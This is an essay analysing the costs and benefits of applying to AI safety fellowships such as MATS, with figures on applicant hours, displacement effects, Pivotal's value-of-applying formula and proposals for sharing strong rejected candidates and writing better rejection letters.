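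A 2011 study of NIH applicants by Jacob and Lefgren found that winning a grant of about $1.7 million led scientists to publish only one extra paper over the next five years, as reported in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026). A likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, each may have displaced another scientist from a different grant, and a comparison of NIH applicants would miss that scientist.

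Stavropoulou and Viney compared 408 finalists who won early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016 with 406 who didn't. They weighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age, institution, previous funding and publications. The winners went on to raise more research money. Overall they did not publish significantly more papers or receive significantly more citations, though among women the winners' work was cited more. This method is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, because the panel may have chosen winners for strengths that don't appear in the data.

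To get a clean comparison, Stavropoulou and Viney left out the 45 losing finalists, of 451, who had won an early-career award from another funder. So about 10% of the rejected finalists found a close substitute, and the true share may be higher, since the study had no data on the schemes of some other large funders. Finalists who had applied before had nearly twice the odds of winning, much as returning applicants do better at MATS.

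If a place makes little difference to a person's later work, the winner's gain and the displaced applicant's loss are both small. For two equally good applicants, the gain and loss cancel whatever their size, so it makes no difference to the field which of them gets the place. The size of the effect matters when one applicant would cope much better with rejection than the other.

### What the queue costs

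yeedrag recorded the time spent on each of seven applications in 2025.

| Programme | Hours |
|---|---|
| MATS | 22 |
| Astra | 17.5 |
| SPAR | 9 |
| MARS | 4 |
| LASR | 4 |
| ERA | 3.5 |
| Berkeley research centre (CHAI) | 3 |

The total is 61 hours, counting the two-hour coding test shared by MATS and Astra only once. ERA's application took less than a sixth as long as MATS's, although yeedrag believed that only about 1% of ERA's applicants got an offer. ERA started with a short form and a recorded answer to one question, and held long interviews only with the few remaining applicants. At MATS, 13 of the 22 hours were spent on applications to particular mentors.

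These figures allow a rough estimate of the time applicants spend on a whole round. Suppose all 2,203 applicants to MATS in summer 2026 spent an hour and a half on the first form, the 804 who reached the mentors spent half as long as yeedrag did on mentor applications, and the 519 who got further spent half as long as yeedrag did on a work test. The total would be about 9,300 hours, or 74 for each of the 126 places. A full-time fellow works about 480 hours in 12 weeks, so applicants as a group would spend about 15% as much time trying to get in as the fellows spend on research.

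*New talent is coming to AI safety* makes a similar calculation for a single job. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, the 499 who are rejected spend 1,996 of the 2,000 hours. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-written and take almost no effort, serious candidates still spend 200 hours. Some of this time is useful in other ways, since a research proposal written for one mentor may become a real project, and practice helps with the next application.

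Reviewers spend less time on each application than applicants do, but many reviewers are the senior people the field is short of. One organisation in the same interviews had 670 applications for a single post. Reported review times ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate, which would come to between 6 and 56 hours for that post, before any interviews. Faster reviews make it easier to miss an unusual candidate.

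Loss of morale is harder to measure. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes how its writer spent about seven months concentrating on applications, found it discouraging, and began offering unpaid help to existing projects instead. The post recommends this to people who can motivate themselves, have struggled to find a position, expect AI to advance quickly and have enough money to live on. One volunteer who had helped competently for a while ended up running Alignment Ecosystem Development, which provides online resources for people in the field.

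A volunteer displaces no one if nobody else would have done the work. But several commenters objected that people with children, debts or no family support can't work for nothing, and some suggested volunteering on evenings and weekends alongside a paid job. Another warned that policy work is hard to begin without contacts or credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. Unpaid work also does little to solve the shortage of supervision.

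### When another application is worth making

The formula behind Pivotal's calculator for prospective applicants is:

**Value of applying = chance of success × (financial value + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of what you learn − cost of your time.**

Pivotal's first example showed that an undergraduate with little to give up should apply even with a 2% chance. The second example in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* is a professional with a 10% chance who would earn £16,000 in an existing job during the fellowship. An ordinary place would give this person £7,500 in financial value, including the stipend and expenses, and £10,000 in other benefits, including contacts, career prospects and doing good. The gain over the job would be only £1,500, and a 10% chance of that is worth £150. Adding £10 for information and subtracting £180 for three hours' work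 on the application gives −£20. The result would be £40 if the application took two hours, and £180 for a senior place with a higher stipend, even at three hours.

The professional is five times as likely to get in as the student but has much less reason to apply. Whether applying is worthwhile depends more on what the applicant would give up than on the acceptance rate.

A commenter objected that many applicants already apply for as much as they have energy for, so each application takes the place of another, perhaps one with better odds. They also said that most programmes give no feedback, so an applicant learns less from a long shot than from an application likely to reach an interview. They added that repeated rejection is demoralising, and that an applicant's current job may also offer contacts and a chance to do good, which the calculator counts only for the fellowship.

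The post's author agreed that users should count the non-financial value of their current work, but thought most people would do so without being told. The author was less worried about the other points, because the fellowship takes more than 100 times as long as the application. On morale, the author suggested that an unemployed person who hates applying could value an hour at, for example, £200. With the undergraduate's other numbers, four hours at £200 would make applying worth −£540, and the result would be negative for anyone who values their time at more than £65 an hour. The formula can therefore include discouragement, but users who enter only their hourly wage will leave it out.

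The calculator also leaves out displacement, though Pivotal's post acknowledges that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances. If the programme will fill all its places anyway, those small reductions add up to exactly the applicant's own chance of getting in. An applicant who gets in still receives the stipend and career benefits, but most of the good they do there would have happened without them.

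Suppose half of the other benefits are good done for the world, and a displaced applicant would have done 90% as much good with the place but does none without it. The undergraduate's result falls from £180 to £108, so applying is still worthwhile. The professional's result for a senior place falls from £180 to −£270. Replaceability is therefore a better reason for a well-paid professional to hesitate than for a student with a free summer.

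The post's closing advice is less balanced than the formula. It tells readers to trust the numbers if they doubt a positive answer, but to apply anyway if a negative answer feels wrong. Pivotal benefits from having more good applicants, so its advice may be biased toward applying.

### Sharing strong candidates and writing better rejections

An organisation that turns down a strong finalist could tell other employers about them. High Impact Professionals, which helps people find jobs that do a lot of good, gives organisations a link to send to their best rejected candidates, who can then join its directory. The directory has more than 200 such candidates, referred by over 40 organisations. High Impact Professionals had not yet heard of anyone getting a job specifically through this feature, but most of the candidates had joined only in 2025, and news of hires can take months or years to reach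 it.

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for the best people they reject. A letter would describe the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the fellowship had no place for them, and suggest that other programmes fast-track their application. According to the post, probably only the largest fellowships could start this practice, because the letters take longer to write than standard rejections and are useful only if other programmes trust them. A fellowship also has some reason not to recommend a strong candidate to a competitor if it hopes that person will apply again.

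Either scheme helps most when the receiving organisation would otherwise leave a place empty. In the example of Anna and David, finding such a place for David raises Anna's contribution from −1 to 8. If the other programme can already fill its places with good people, a recommendation mostly changes which of them is rejected, though it may still save reviewers some time. Governance fellowships with unfilled places would therefore be a better starting point than MATS or Anthropic.

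Sharing also has a risk. At present, an applicant whom one programme misjudges can get a fresh assessment at the next. If programmes relied heavily on each other's opinions, an early mistake would hurt the applicant's chances at later programmes, and people without a letter might start to look weak. Programmes could limit this risk by using recommendations only to invite additional people to interview, never to reject anyone.

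More informative rejection letters would be easier to introduce. Most letters tell everybody to apply again, which is good advice for applicants who narrowly missed a place but not for those who applied to the wrong kind of programme. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, is one of a few programmes that do better. It has seven versions of its letter for different reasons for rejection. Detailed personal feedback takes a lot of staff time, but a programme that has already scored its applicants could, with little extra work, tell them how far they got and roughly how they ranked.

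Under Pivotal's formula, a student with the undergraduate's numbers and a 10% chance of success gains about £1,180 by applying again, while one with a 0.3% chance loses about £30. A letter that keeps the first student from giving up is therefore far more valuable to its reader than one that persuades the second to stop. Telling applicants with little chance the truth still helps everyone else, because fewer of them reapply and reviewers have more time for each remaining application. Scores near the cutoff are too unreliable for an exact rank to mean much, so it would be more honest to give applicants a broad band, such as the top tenth of those rejected.
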